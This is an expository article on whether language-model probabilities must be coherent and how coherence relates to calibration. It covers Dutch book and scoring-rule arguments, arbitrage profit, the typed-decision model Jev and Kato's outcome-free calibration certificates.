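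A language model does not lose money by stating probabilities, and even a person with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out. According to *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2008), de Finetti had a different worry about his criterion, which was that people who must name prices may adjust them to what they expect an opponent to think. He proposed a second criterion that has no opponent and uses squared error, later known as the Brier score.

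### A rival that scores better in every outcome

Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended de Finetti's second criterion from squared error to every continuous proper score. They add up the scores for all the questions in a set, with lower totals better, and prove two things:

- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a strictly better total in every possible outcome.
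- If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible outcome.

The nearest pair to 0.7 and 0.6 that sums to one is 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.15 lower. The table gives the sum of the two squared errors.

| Forecast | Total if the claim is supported | Total if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.450 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.650 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

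The coherent pair is better by 0.045 either way, and finding it took no knowledge of whether the claim is supported.

Pythagoras's theorem explains the improvement. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. Both outcomes lie on the line of coherent pairs, and the shortest path from (0.7, 0.6) to that line meets it at a right angle at (0.55, 0.45). The squared distance from the original forecast to either outcome is therefore the squared distance to the line, 2 × 0.15² = 0.045, plus the squared distance from the nearest coherent pair to the outcome. Moving the forecast to that pair removes the 0.045. With more questions, the angle can be wider than a right angle, which increases the gain. Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a more general measure of divergence to cover other proper scores. Hess and Levine use Predd and colleagues' proof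 to show that the gain is always at least the divergence between the original forecast and the nearest coherent one.

When the probabilities of a claim and its negation don't sum to one, adjusting them so that they do can guarantee a reduction in squared error equal to half the square of the original sum's distance from one. The reduction is 0.045 for a sum of 1.3 but only 0.005 for a sum of 1.1, so mild incoherence adds little squared error.

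The theorem shows that the pair is faulty but not which answer to change. Any coherent pair whose first number lies between about 0.526 and 0.570 beats 0.7 and 0.6 in both outcomes, and the nearest coherent pair depends on the scoring rule. With log loss it is about 0.555 and 0.445. If squared error on the first question counted three times as much as on the second, it would be 0.625 and 0.375. The pair 0.7 and 0.3 has no guaranteed advantage, because its total squared error is 0.98 if the claim is not supported, but it could still be the best repair. If the model's answers to the positive question are calibrated and its answers to the negated question are not, keeping the 0.7 and discarding the 0.6 will give better scores on average than adjusting both numbers equally. Choosing between these repairs requires the outcome data that a calibration test uses.

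### Arbitrage profit

Almost any set of separately stated probabilities will be slightly incoherent, so simply labeling models coherent or incoherent is of little use for comparing them. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on questions about share prices and measured the degree of incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee.

They first list the outcomes that the questions can distinguish. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it does not, and let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event *i*. The bettor chooses a stake $b_i$ on each event, with a positive stake for buying tickets and a negative one for selling them. The arbitrage profit is

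$$\ell_\infty(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{j}\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The sum on the right is the bettor's profit in outcome *j*, and the minimum is the profit in the worst outcome. The bettor chooses the stakes that make this minimum as large as possible. Without a limit, the bettor could increase any guaranteed profit forever by doubling the bets, so the stakes may add up to at most 1. This is a linear program, an optimization problem that computers solve quickly and exactly. For the pair 0.7 and 0.6, the bettor sells half a ticket on each statement and makes 0.30 / 2 = 0.15.

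That is also how far each number had to move to reach 0.55 and 0.45. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the arbitrage profit always equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, where the distance between two sets is the largest change in any single number. The profit cannot exceed this distance because, if the nearest coherent probabilities were the true ones, each ticket would be mispriced by at most that much. A bettor with a total stake of 1 could then not expect to make more than the distance, and a guaranteed profit cannot exceed an expected one. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, shows that the best stakes reach this limit.

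In their worked example, a model estimated a share's next-day return, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the wide range's. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. If the return lands between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third on one of the narrow ranges and pays out a third on the wide one. Otherwise, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, 0.0334 / 3, or about 0.011 per unit staked. Raising each narrow probability by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by the same amount would make the probabilities coherent.

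Rounding to four decimal places moves a probability by at most 0.00005, and because arbitrage profit is linked to distance, rounding cannot create a larger profit than that. A model that rounds its verbalized probabilities to the nearest 0.05 could show a profit of up to 0.025 from rounding alone. Arbitrage profit also depends only on the worst problem in a set. If a model gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.6, the profit is 0.15, and it is still 0.15 if the model does the same for a second, unrelated claim, so arbitrage profit does not measure how widespread the violations are.

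### When a system combines several answers

Incoherence causes practical trouble when software uses more than one answer. In the earlier infection example, the model directly gives a 0.8 chance of recovery within a week, but its answers split by cause imply 0.66. Suppose a clinic sends patients home if this chance is above 0.75. It will send the patient home if its software asks the direct question, but not if the software splits the question by cause.

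The same problem arises without a threshold. Suppose that giving antibiotics to a patient who does not need them does 10 units of harm, and withholding them from one who does need them does 8. A model assigns 0.7 to "the infection is bacterial" and 0.6 to "the infection is not bacterial". Software that uses both probabilities calculates an expected harm of 0.6 × 10 = 6 units from treating and 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 from waiting, so it selects waiting. Software that uses only the first probability, and subtracts it from one to get the second, calculates 0.3 × 10 = 3 from treating and the same 5.6 from waiting, so it selects treatment.

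Subtraction makes the second program coherent, but only by hiding the disagreement. If the programmer had asked the negated question instead, subtraction would have assigned 0.4 to a bacterial infection, and the program would have waited. Anyone who picks the wording can therefore determine the decision, which matters if that person stands to gain from it.

Andrews extends the requirement to different wordings of the same problem. To test a model, he would choose one formal problem, describe it in several ways, and count any difference between the answers as a violation. He would also keep the model in one role throughout, such as weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

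This practical argument does not apply to a system that uses one question in one fixed wording, like the hospital's in the previous section. It becomes stronger as a system uses more related questions and lets users phrase them.

### What supporters concede

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate coherent but useless probabilities with the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. That forecaster gives probability 1 to every event that includes this outcome and 0 to every other event, so the answers to any set of questions are coherent, but nearly all of them are badly wrong. Andrews therefore proposes arbitrage profit as one of several measurements or training signals, because driving it to zero would not determine what probabilities the model gives.

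Measured incoherence also depends on which questions are asked. The model that answers 0.7 has an arbitrage profit of zero if it is asked only whether the claim is supported, but adding the negated question raises the profit to 0.15. In the weather example, the answers 0.8 for warm and 0.7 for rainy are coherent on their own, and the incoherence appears only when the model is also asked about both together. If the earlier answers stay the same, adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it. A profit of zero therefore shows coherence only on the questions asked, and a fair comparison of two models has to use the same questions for both.

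Another difficulty is that full coherence requires a probability of 1 for every necessary truth and 0 for every necessary falsehood. The statement "the quintillionth decimal digit of π is 7" must be one or the other, but someone who has not computed the digit would more sensibly say 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar cases, in which a moderate probability reflects the person's evidence better than a coherent extreme. Tests of language models mostly avoid this problem by using relations that are easy to see, such as a range and its two halves. The demand for coherence is less convincing when the relations between questions are hard to work out.

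### Hájek's mirror-image objection

The philosopher Hájek (2008) argues that the theorems do not prove that rationality requires coherence. He examines four arguments for that conclusion, including the betting argument and the argument from accuracy. Each starts from a theorem of the form "if your probabilities are incoherent, there exists something bad", such as a set of bets that is sure to lose. For each theorem, he finds a mirror-image theorem that would support the opposite conclusion equally well.

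Incoherent probabilities make a sure loss possible (a Dutch book), but they also make a sure gain possible (a "Czech book"). A bettor who sells the model tickets at 0.7 and 0.6 makes a sure 0.30, but a careless bettor who buys both tickets from the model at those prices loses a sure 0.30 to it. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain seems to be an equally good reason not to be.

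Hájek also proposes breaking the tie by considering bets at better prices than the forecaster's own as well as bets at exactly those prices. A coherent forecaster who gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.3 to its negation would buy the two tickets at 0.6 and 0.2. Together they cost 0.8 and are certain to pay 1. Coherent forecasters can therefore have sure gains too, but only incoherent ones can suffer sure losses from bets that each look fair or favourable to them.

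This repair assumes that forecasters should accept every such bet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes. Pettigrew (2020) concludes in *The Dutch Book Arguments* that small changes to the betting argument can answer some objections, but that two others require a complete redesign and one has no answer yet.

The objection concerns whether incoherence is a fault, and it doesn't affect arbitrage profit as a measure of incoherence. Swapping the two sides of a Dutch book produces a Czech book of the same size, and that size equals the distance from the scores to the nearest coherent set.

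The argument from accuracy also requires that coherent forecasts not have rivals that always beat them. Otherwise, becoming coherent would not remove the defect. Predd and colleagues' second result rules out such rivals, but only for proper scores. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), shows how it fails for absolute error, the distance between a probability and the outcome. Someone who gives 1/6 to each face of a fair die has a total absolute error of 5/6 + 5 × 1/6, or about 1.67, on every roll. Someone who gives 0 to every face has a total error of only 1, despite being absurdly certain that the die will not land on any of them. Under squared error, the sensible forecast does better, with a total of about 0.83 compared with 1 for the absurd one.

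The reply to Hájek therefore depends on a reason to prefer proper scores. Joyce argues that any coherent set of probabilities could be the right one for someone who knew the objective chances, so a reasonable score should not rule any of them out in advance. A sceptic can object that, from the start, this premise protects only coherent forecasts.

Researchers who test language models have a more modest reason. They already use the Brier score and log loss because both are proper. The proof that they are proper weights the two outcomes by *q* and 1 − *q*, where *q* can be the share of claims that turn out true. The shares of true and false claims sum to one even if the model is incoherent, so the proof need not assume that the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation do too. Researchers who score models against outcomes can therefore use the accuracy argument without first assuming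 that the models' probabilities should be coherent.

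## The view that separately asked questions need not agree

A developer can accept everything in the previous section about coherent forecasts and still deny that users should expect a model's separate answers to be coherent. On this view, each score applies to one question in one form, and users should rely on it only in the form they have tested. TypeSafe, the company that makes the typed-decision model Jev, holds this view most clearly.

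### Jev and its documentation

TypeSafe released Jev in early access on September 15, 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines this kind of model as one that takes a *state*, which is a text or a data record, and a set of questions. The caller lists the permitted answers to each question in the request, and the model returns a probability for every permitted answer.

Jev's main question types are Choice, which offers a list of options; Noul, which asks whether a statement is true; and Score, which rates the state on a scale. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows Jev's answers about a support ticket from a customer whose payouts keep failing. When Jev had to choose among four teams, it gave billing a probability of 0.97. For yes/no questions, it gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund.

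TypeSafe trains Jev with a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the goal is for answers with a probability of 80% to be correct about 80% of the time. In the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the company's founder promised "calibrated probabilities" with every answer.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, reports that TypeSafe's documentation also advised users not to expect the model's probabilities for separate questions to satisfy arithmetic identities, and gave two examples. In one, the probabilities for a question and its negation summed to 1.19. In the other, Jev gave a question 0.22 when it returned a single probability, but gave "yes" only 0.01 when the request listed yes and no as options. A later revision of the documentation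 removed the examples.

Kato proves that a model can be calibrated on each question, meaning that its answers match the observed frequencies, even if its answers to related questions are inconsistent in every case.

### Why isolation helps with testing

TypeSafe explains in the *Introduction* to its documentation that Jev evaluates every question in isolation, even when one request contains several. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) notes that Jev's answer to a question therefore depends only on the state and that question. Li and colleagues checked this by asking ten questions separately and then all in one request. The answers changed by 0.0116 on average, about as much as when the researchers repeated a request (0.0118).

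Isolation means that a test of one question stays valid when a programmer adds others to the request. Users cannot assume this of Jev's imitators. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that a model that reads all the questions in a single pass may answer one of them differently because of the others. The drawback of isolation is that Jev cannot use its answer to a question when it answers that question's negation.

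### Absolute and relative questions

Li and colleagues report the developer's explanation that the forms disagree because a yes/no question is absolute while a choice is relative to its options. The failing payouts in the support ticket could be both a billing problem and a technical problem, so separate yes/no questions might reasonably give 0.9 and 0.7. A choice question asks which one team should take the ticket, so its probabilities must sum to 1 across the teams.

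The numbers can also differ when the list leaves something out. Suppose a customer writes only to say thank you, and separate yes/no questions give probabilities of 0.06 for billing and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 for the other three teams. If no message belongs to more than one team, the probability that this one belongs to billing, given that it belongs to one of the four, is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. Both 0.06 and 0.6 are then correct, but only 0.6 exceeds a threshold of 0.5.

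This explanation does not cover either of TypeSafe's examples. A question and its negation are both yes/no questions, so both are absolute. The options "yes" and "no" do not overlap or leave anything out, so the relative probability of "yes" should equal the absolute one. Loose wording could account for some sums below 1. If a model treats "not satisfied" as "dissatisfied", an indifferent customer fits neither description. A sum of 1.19 would be reasonable only if the model treated the two statements as compatible, and then the second would no longer be the negation of the first.

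### Thresholds and rankings

Many users, like the hospital in the earlier example, need only one decision from one question. A company that wants to flag refund requests can test a yes/no question on several hundred old tickets and pick a threshold with an acceptable error rate. That threshold may not work for another form of the question, and TypeSafe advises against reusing it. In its example, Jev returns 0.22 for one form of the question and 0.01 when "yes" is listed as an option, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag the case only in the first form.

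Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that companies have to do such testing themselves. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive very different mail, and Jev gives both the same probability for the same email, so its probabilities may be calibrated for only one of them. Molas recommends that companies treat Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrate them on their own labelled examples. A company could instead describe its usual mail in the state, but it would still need labelled examples to find out whether that helped.

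Recalibration may not take many examples. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev sort the messages into 77 categories. Answers with a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44%. Temperature scaling with 50 labelled messages cut the error by a third.

Temperature scaling improves the probabilities for one form of a question without making two forms agree. It never moves a yes/no probability across 0.5, so if a statement and its negation both score above 0.5, their probabilities will still sum to more than 1 afterwards. For example, a temperature of 2 turns 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.60 and 0.55, which sum to 1.15.

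Some users need only a ranking, so accuracy and discrimination matter to them but coherence does not. AI Engineer reports that the recruitment company Jack & Jill has Jev score 6,000 candidates for each job and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. In a test on 150 jobs, Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, compared with 93.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The difference was not statistically significant, but Jev's token costs were 88% lower. Squaring all of Jev's scores would not change these shortlists, although it would turn a coherent 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.49 and 0.09, which no longer sum to 1.

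### Whether a model has one belief

Another argument for the view is that incoherence is a fault in beliefs, and a model may not have a single belief about a claim. It computes an output for each prompt, and Li and colleagues write that a language model "has no single probability for an answer". Its answers to the yes/no form and the choice form might then be like forecasts from two weather forecasters who look at the same charts. If one gives a 30% chance of rain and the other 45%, neither forecaster is being irrational.

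Researchers who use sampled-frequency confidence often rely on the assumption of sampling faithfulness, which presupposes such a belief. Matta and colleagues define two quantities to make it explicit. The credence $c(x,y)$ is the probability, by the model's own lights, that *y* is the correct answer to question *x*. The generation probability $g(x,y)$ is how often the model gives that answer, counting all its wordings together. Sampling faithfulness then means that, at the temperature used in the test,

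$$g(x,y)=c(x,y)\quad\text{for every question and answer.}$$

Credence and generation probability describe different kinds of uncertainty. Credence concerns which answer is correct, and the correct answer does not change from one reply to the next. Generation probability describes the random selection of tokens, which a researcher can alter by changing the temperature. Suppose a model gives one of two single-token answers 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. It will give that answer 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% at 2. Temperature does not change the network or what it has learned, so at most one of these percentages can equal its credence.

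Training can also make the two quantities differ. In the earlier biased-coin example, a model trained to guess correctly would have a *g* of 1 for "heads" even if its *c* were 0.6. A model might also repeat a mistake in every reply because the error is common in its training text, and the agreement between its replies would then be a poor measure of how much evidence it had.

Wording may also affect a model's confidence. Matta and colleagues asked about each of 1,500 facts in two wordings and sampled 16 replies per prompt. The sampled-frequency confidence differed by 0.163 on average between the two wordings, but some of this difference is chance. When an answer's true share is one half, two sets of 16 replies will differ by about 0.14 on average even if the wording has no effect. They will differ by less when the replies are nearly unanimous. The result is therefore only moderate evidence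 that wording has an effect.

Other readouts avoid this assumption but require different ones. A verbalized probability expresses the model's credence only if the model can assess its own uncertainty and report it accurately. Jev does not sample text, but TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, so outsiders cannot tell whether its answers to different forms of question draw on one internal estimate.

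The argument succeeds against the charge that an incoherent model is irrational, but it does not make the model's probabilities safe to combine. The Dutch book in the previous section needs only a pair of prices, and it makes the same profit whether or not the prices came from a belief. Matta and colleagues test whether any coherent set of credences could explain a model's outputs, without assuming that the model has one. If none can, either the credences are incoherent or the readout does not reflect them. They argue that in both cases, software that needs coherent probabilities should not use the outputs.

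### Where the view holds and where it fails

The view is correct when a single decision uses the answer to only one form of a question. If 30% of the cases that score 0.3 are true, a decision rule that uses only the score can do no better than treat 0.3 as the probability. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) accordingly describes calibration as enough for good decisions "in a restricted sense". The guarantee does not cover a user who also has a conflicting score for the same case.

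TypeSafe's documentation recommends splitting complicated questions into parts and combining the answers in code, for example by rating a startup's market size, technical feasibility and differentiation separately. This is compatible with the view that the answers need not agree if the user tests the whole formula against outcomes, since the result is then just another score. The view fails when code treats the separate answers as probabilities of related events without such a test.

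**Comparing answers.** Suppose a company sends a ticket to its refunds team if "the customer is asking for a refund" scores above 0.5, and to general support if "the customer is not asking for a refund" does. It tests the two rules separately and finds that each is wrong on 10% of tickets. When exactly one rule is wrong, the ticket goes to both teams or to neither. This happens to 20% of all tickets if the rules fail on different tickets, and to none if they fail on the same ones. The company can't tell from the separate tests which is the case.

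People often forecast how many cases will fall into each category by adding up probabilities. When Li and colleagues asked Jev about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, the probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. At that rate, the forecast counts for 1,000 cases would total 1,140. A single question asking Jev to choose among the labels would bring the total back to 1,000, though the count for each label could still be wrong.

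**Multiplying answers.** The probability that a customer wants a refund and is entitled to one is the probability that they want it times the probability that they are entitled to it given that they want it. Jev evaluates each question in isolation, so the programmer has to write that condition into the second question or the state. If both unconditional probabilities are 0.5, multiplying them gives 0.25, but the probability that both are true could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Errors also compound, so if three factors are each 10% too high, their product is about 33% too high.

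The view also fails when the wording of the questions determines how the answers should relate. The questions in Li and colleagues' test state that exactly one label applies, so "the label is neutral" and the option "neutral" describe the same event, and the distinction between absolute and relative questions cannot justify giving them different probabilities. Rescaling the probabilities from the three yes/no questions to sum to 1 did not bring them closer to the choice probabilities, so the gap was not due only to their total.

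Someone who holds the view can still respond by choosing the question form that performs best on labelled cases and calculating the other probabilities from its answers. The system is then coherent and still uses the form that was tested. Without labelled cases, the user has no good reason to choose 0.22 over 0.01, and the disagreement may be the only warning that the numbers need checking.

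## Whether calibration implies coherence, or coherence calibration

Kato proves that a model can be calibrated on every question and still be incoherent in every case, using an example small enough to check by hand.

### Two counterexamples

Suppose a company asks a model two separate questions about every email it receives: whether the customer wants a refund (*A*), and whether the customer does not want one (not *A*). The emails come in two equally common kinds.

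| Kind of email | Answer to *A* | Answer to not *A* | Sum | Is *A* true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Never |
| Second | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | Always |

The answers to *A* are calibrated, because none of the emails that get 0 ask for a refund and all of those that get 1 do. The answer to not *A* is always 1/2, and half the emails do not ask for a refund, so these answers are calibrated too. Yet the two answers never add up to 1, so a bettor could make a guaranteed profit on every email.

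The model tells the emails apart perfectly when it answers the first question and not at all when it answers the second. Both sets of answers are calibrated, because a constant forecast at the right frequency is as calibrated as a perfect one. The example also works with answers less extreme than 0 and 1. If the answers to *A* were 0.2 and 0.8, and *A* were true at those rates, the answers to both questions would still be calibrated and the sums would be 0.7 and 1.3.

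Coherence does not imply calibration either. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.3 to *A* and 0.7 to not *A* in half of the cases, and 0.7 and 0.3 in the other half, while *A* is true half the time in both groups. Each pair sums to one, but every probability differs from the actual frequency by 0.2.

### What calibration does imply

If a model is marginally calibrated, meaning that its answers to each question are calibrated on their own, then its *average* answers are coherent. *A* is true in 30% of the cases where such a model answers 0.3, in 40% of those where it answers 0.4, and so on. Its average answer to *A* over all cases therefore equals the share of cases in which *A* is true. Likewise, its average answer to not *A* equals the share in which *A* is false, so the two averages sum to one. The argument works for any bundle, because shares of a single set of cases always obey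 the axioms of probability. In the email example, both averages are 1/2.

This makes it possible to prove miscalibration without knowing any outcomes. In Li and colleagues' test, Jev's answers about three labels, exactly one of which applied in each case, summed to 1.14 on average. The true shares sum to 1, so for at least one label the average answer was too high by at least 0.14 / 3, or about 0.047. The same reasoning applies to inequalities. If a model's answers average 0.8 for "the team won the final" and 0.2 for "the team reached the final", the two sets of answers cannot both be calibrated.

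In this test, the sums that are too high and those that are too low have to offset each other. In the email example, the sums miss 1 by an average of 1/2, but half are too low and half too high, and both questions are perfectly calibrated. An auditor who reports the average size of the gap is measuring incoherence, not marginal miscalibration.

The result also requires the forecasts for each question to be calibrated separately. Many benchmarks pool the answers to different questions, which is a weaker test. Van Fraassen's *Calibration* (1983) gives an example in which a forecaster answers three questions on each of 100 days.

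| Question | Forecast every day | Share of days on which it was true |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain? | 0.3 | 0 |
| Will it rain or snow? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Will it rain, snow or hail? | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The forecaster gave a probability of 0.3 two hundred times, and the event happened 60 times, which is exactly 30%. The pooled forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts for two of the questions are off by 0.3 and "rain, snow or hail" got a lower probability than "rain or snow".

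A stricter condition, joint calibration, does guarantee coherence in individual cases. It compares each answer with what happens in the cases where the model gave the same answers to *every* question in the bundle. Take all the cases with the answers 0.7 and 0.6. Joint calibration would require *A* to be true in 70% of them and false in 60%, which is impossible. In symbols, let *F* be the bundle of answers and let *Z* be the list of ones and zeros that records which of the statements are true. Joint calibration means that

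$$F=\mathbb{E}[Z\mid F],$$

so each bundle is the average of *Z* over the cases that received that bundle. An average of possible outcomes is coherent, by the same geometry that de Finetti's theorem uses. The only exceptions are bundles that together have probability zero.

| Condition | Each question's answers must match the frequency among | What must be coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean calibration | all cases, on average | the average answers |
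| Marginal calibration | cases with the same answer to that question | the average answers |
| Joint calibration | cases with the same answers to all the questions | almost every bundle |

Each condition implies the ones above it. The email example fails joint calibration because none of the emails that get 0 and 1/2 ask for a refund, so the answer to not *A* should have been 1.

Software that acts on several answers at once needs something close to joint calibration. Testing for this directly is rarely feasible, since ten questions with ten possible answers each allow ten billion combinations of answers. Finding incoherence in a model's probabilities is an easy way to show that they are not jointly calibrated.

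### How much miscalibration the answers can prove

Kato asks how large a calibration error one can prove from a model's answers alone. For a given set of answers, he finds the logically possible pattern of outcomes under which the model is best calibrated. The calibration error under that pattern is the largest one can prove without knowing the outcomes.

His example has four equally common pairs of answers. The last two columns give the profit a bettor can guarantee by trading at most half a ticket on each question.

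| Answer to *A* | Answer to not *A* | Sum | Profit if each bet depends only on its own question's answer | Profit if bets can depend on both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Average | | 1 | 1/16 | 3/16 |

The profits are lower bounds on calibration error. If the answers to a question are calibrated, tickets priced at 0.3 pay out 0.3 on average, so a bettor who looks only at that price breaks even on average. If the calibration error is 0.05, the bettor cannot average more than 0.05 profit per ticket. With half a ticket on each of the two questions, the average profit is at most the average of their calibration errors, so a guaranteed profit of 1/16 means the average error is at least 1/16.

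To earn it, the bettor buys *A* at a price of 0 and sells it at 1, and buys not *A* at 3/4, sells it at 1/4 and does not trade it at 1/2. In the first two rows, buying *A* for nothing or selling it for the full payout cannot lose money but may not make any. In the third row, half a ticket on each statement costs 0.375 and pays 0.5. In the fourth, the bettor sells the same tickets for 0.625 and pays out 0.5. Guaranteeing a profit in the first two rows as well would require buying not *A* in one and selling it in the other, but its price is 1/2 in both.

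The bound cannot be higher, because one possible pattern of outcomes gives an error of exactly 1/16. Suppose *A* is true exactly when the answer to it is 1. The answers to *A* are then calibrated, and so is the answer of 1/2 to not *A*. The answers of 3/4 and 1/4 to not *A* make up half the cases and are each off by 1/4, so the error is 1/8 for not *A* and averages 1/16 over the two questions.

A bettor who can look at both answers makes 3/16 on average, which is the lower bound on joint calibration error. A bettor who has to place the same bets in every case cannot guarantee a profit, because the average answers are coherent, so the lower bound on mean calibration error is 0. Kato proves that whenever the answers take finitely many values, the smallest possible calibration error of each kind equals the largest average profit of a bettor with the corresponding information. An auditor who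 reported the average distance from coherence here, 3/16, as marginal calibration error would be claiming three times the error that can be proved from the answers.

The bounds do not show which answers are miscalibrated. If a model always answers 0.8 to both *A* and not *A*, its calibration errors on the two average at least 0.3. Its answers to *A* could be perfectly calibrated and its answers to not *A* off by 0.6, or the reverse.

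The marginal bound is also unstable. Suppose that in the email example the answers to not *A* are 0.499 for the first kind of email and 0.501 for the second, instead of 0.5 for both. Each answer now identifies the kind of email, so conditioning on one answer is the same as conditioning on both, and the bound jumps from 0 to just over 1/4. Rounding the answers to two decimal places brings it back to 0. For real models, Kato therefore allows the size of a bet to change only gradually with the price. This gives a smaller but stable bound, about 0.0005 in this example at one of the settings from his study. The new bound is positive whenever the original is.

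### A study of four predictors

Kato tested four predictors with the stable bound, using no outcomes. They were Jev; Eikos-4B, a typed-decision model that anyone can download; Qwen3.5-4B, the general model that Eikos is built on; and DeBERTa, a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The predictors sorted news stories into four topics (the AG News data set) and encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBpedia-14). For each text, the bundle contained one question that listed all the labels, a yes/no question about each label, and another about its negation. The bundle for each encyclopedia entry also contained questions about five combinations of labels.

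After a pilot with 200 texts per data set, Kato registered the analysis in advance and collected answers on up to 10,000 new texts. The results are certificates, which are lower bounds on the marginal calibration error averaged over the bundle. The certificates allow for sampling noise, so if the texts are independent draws from one source, the chance that any of the seven exceeds the true error is at most 5%.

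| Predictor | News stories | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | no certificate |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven certificates were positive, and each became positive after 170 to 1,580 texts. Jev has no certificate for the encyclopedia entries because its pilot results did not meet the registered criterion for collecting more data.

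The sizes of the certificates are more informative than the fact that all seven are positive, because few people would expect any model to be perfectly calibrated. An average error of at least 0.19 is a serious problem for anyone who uses Qwen3.5-4B's answers as probabilities, while an error of 0.029 might be tolerable. The table can't be used to rank the models by error, however, because a model with a low certificate could still have a large error that can't be detected from its answers alone. Kato also estimated the errors using the correct labels, and the certificates were between about half and nine tenths of these estimates.

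Much simpler bets that didn't depend on the model's answers did about as well. Their bounds were slightly higher than the certificates in five of the seven cases and equal in one. They were lower only for DeBERTa on the news stories, at 0.061 compared with 0.070. Such bets can detect incoherence only in the average answers, so for these models, checking whether the averages add up would have revealed about as much as the full method did.

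### Why a certificate of zero proves nothing

A model whose answers are always coherent gets a certificate of zero, however wrong it is. A model that answers only one question whose answer is uncertain also gets zero, because its probabilities might all be right. Jev's pilot bound on the encyclopedia entries was also 0, but this is weak evidence about its calibration because the pilot used only 200 texts.

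Answers can contradict each other and still have a marginal bound of zero. Kato imagines a model asked about rolls of a fair die. When it has to choose among the six faces, it gives 0.83 to a face picked at random and 0.034 to each of the others, but when asked about each face separately, it answers 1/6. The 0.83 is overconfident because the die is fair, but nobody could prove this from the answers alone, since all of them would be calibrated if the model's favoured face came up 83% of the time.

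Developers could also remove the evidence by forcing the answers to be coherent. Predd and colleagues' theorem guarantees that moving to the nearest coherent answers improves the total score, but Kato shows that it can make marginal calibration worse. In the email example, the nearest coherent answers to *A* and not *A* are 1/4 and 3/4 for the first kind of email, and 3/4 and 1/4 for the second. The total squared error per email falls from 0.25 to 0.125, because the answers to *A* now use the information in the answers to not *A*, which differ between the two kinds of email. But *A* is never true when its answer is 1/4 and always true when it is 3/4, so the calibration error on both questions rises from 0 to 1/4. The certificate is zero both before and after the change.

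### Dawid's theorem

Statisticians had debated the connection long before language models. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated.

The forecaster in the theorem has one probability distribution over all possible sequences of weather, and each day's forecast is the probability it gives to rain the next day, given everything observed so far. Someone else picks days for a test, using any rule that doesn't depend on future weather, such as "every day with a forecast near 30%" or "every day after a rainy one". The forecaster must be certain that, if the test includes infinitely many days, the difference between the share of rainy days and the average forecast on the chosen days will shrink to zero.

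The proof treats forecasting as a fair game. Each day's error is the outcome, 1 for rain or 0 for no rain, minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error is zero whatever happened before, so the running total of errors behaves like a gambler's winnings at fair odds. The errors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average error over *n* test days has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000. Dawid uses a standard theorem about fair games to show that the average error goes to zero with probability 1.

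That probability is the forecaster's own, so the theorem does not guarantee that the forecaster is actually calibrated. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the paper, describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but one of their forecasts will probably be wrong within days.

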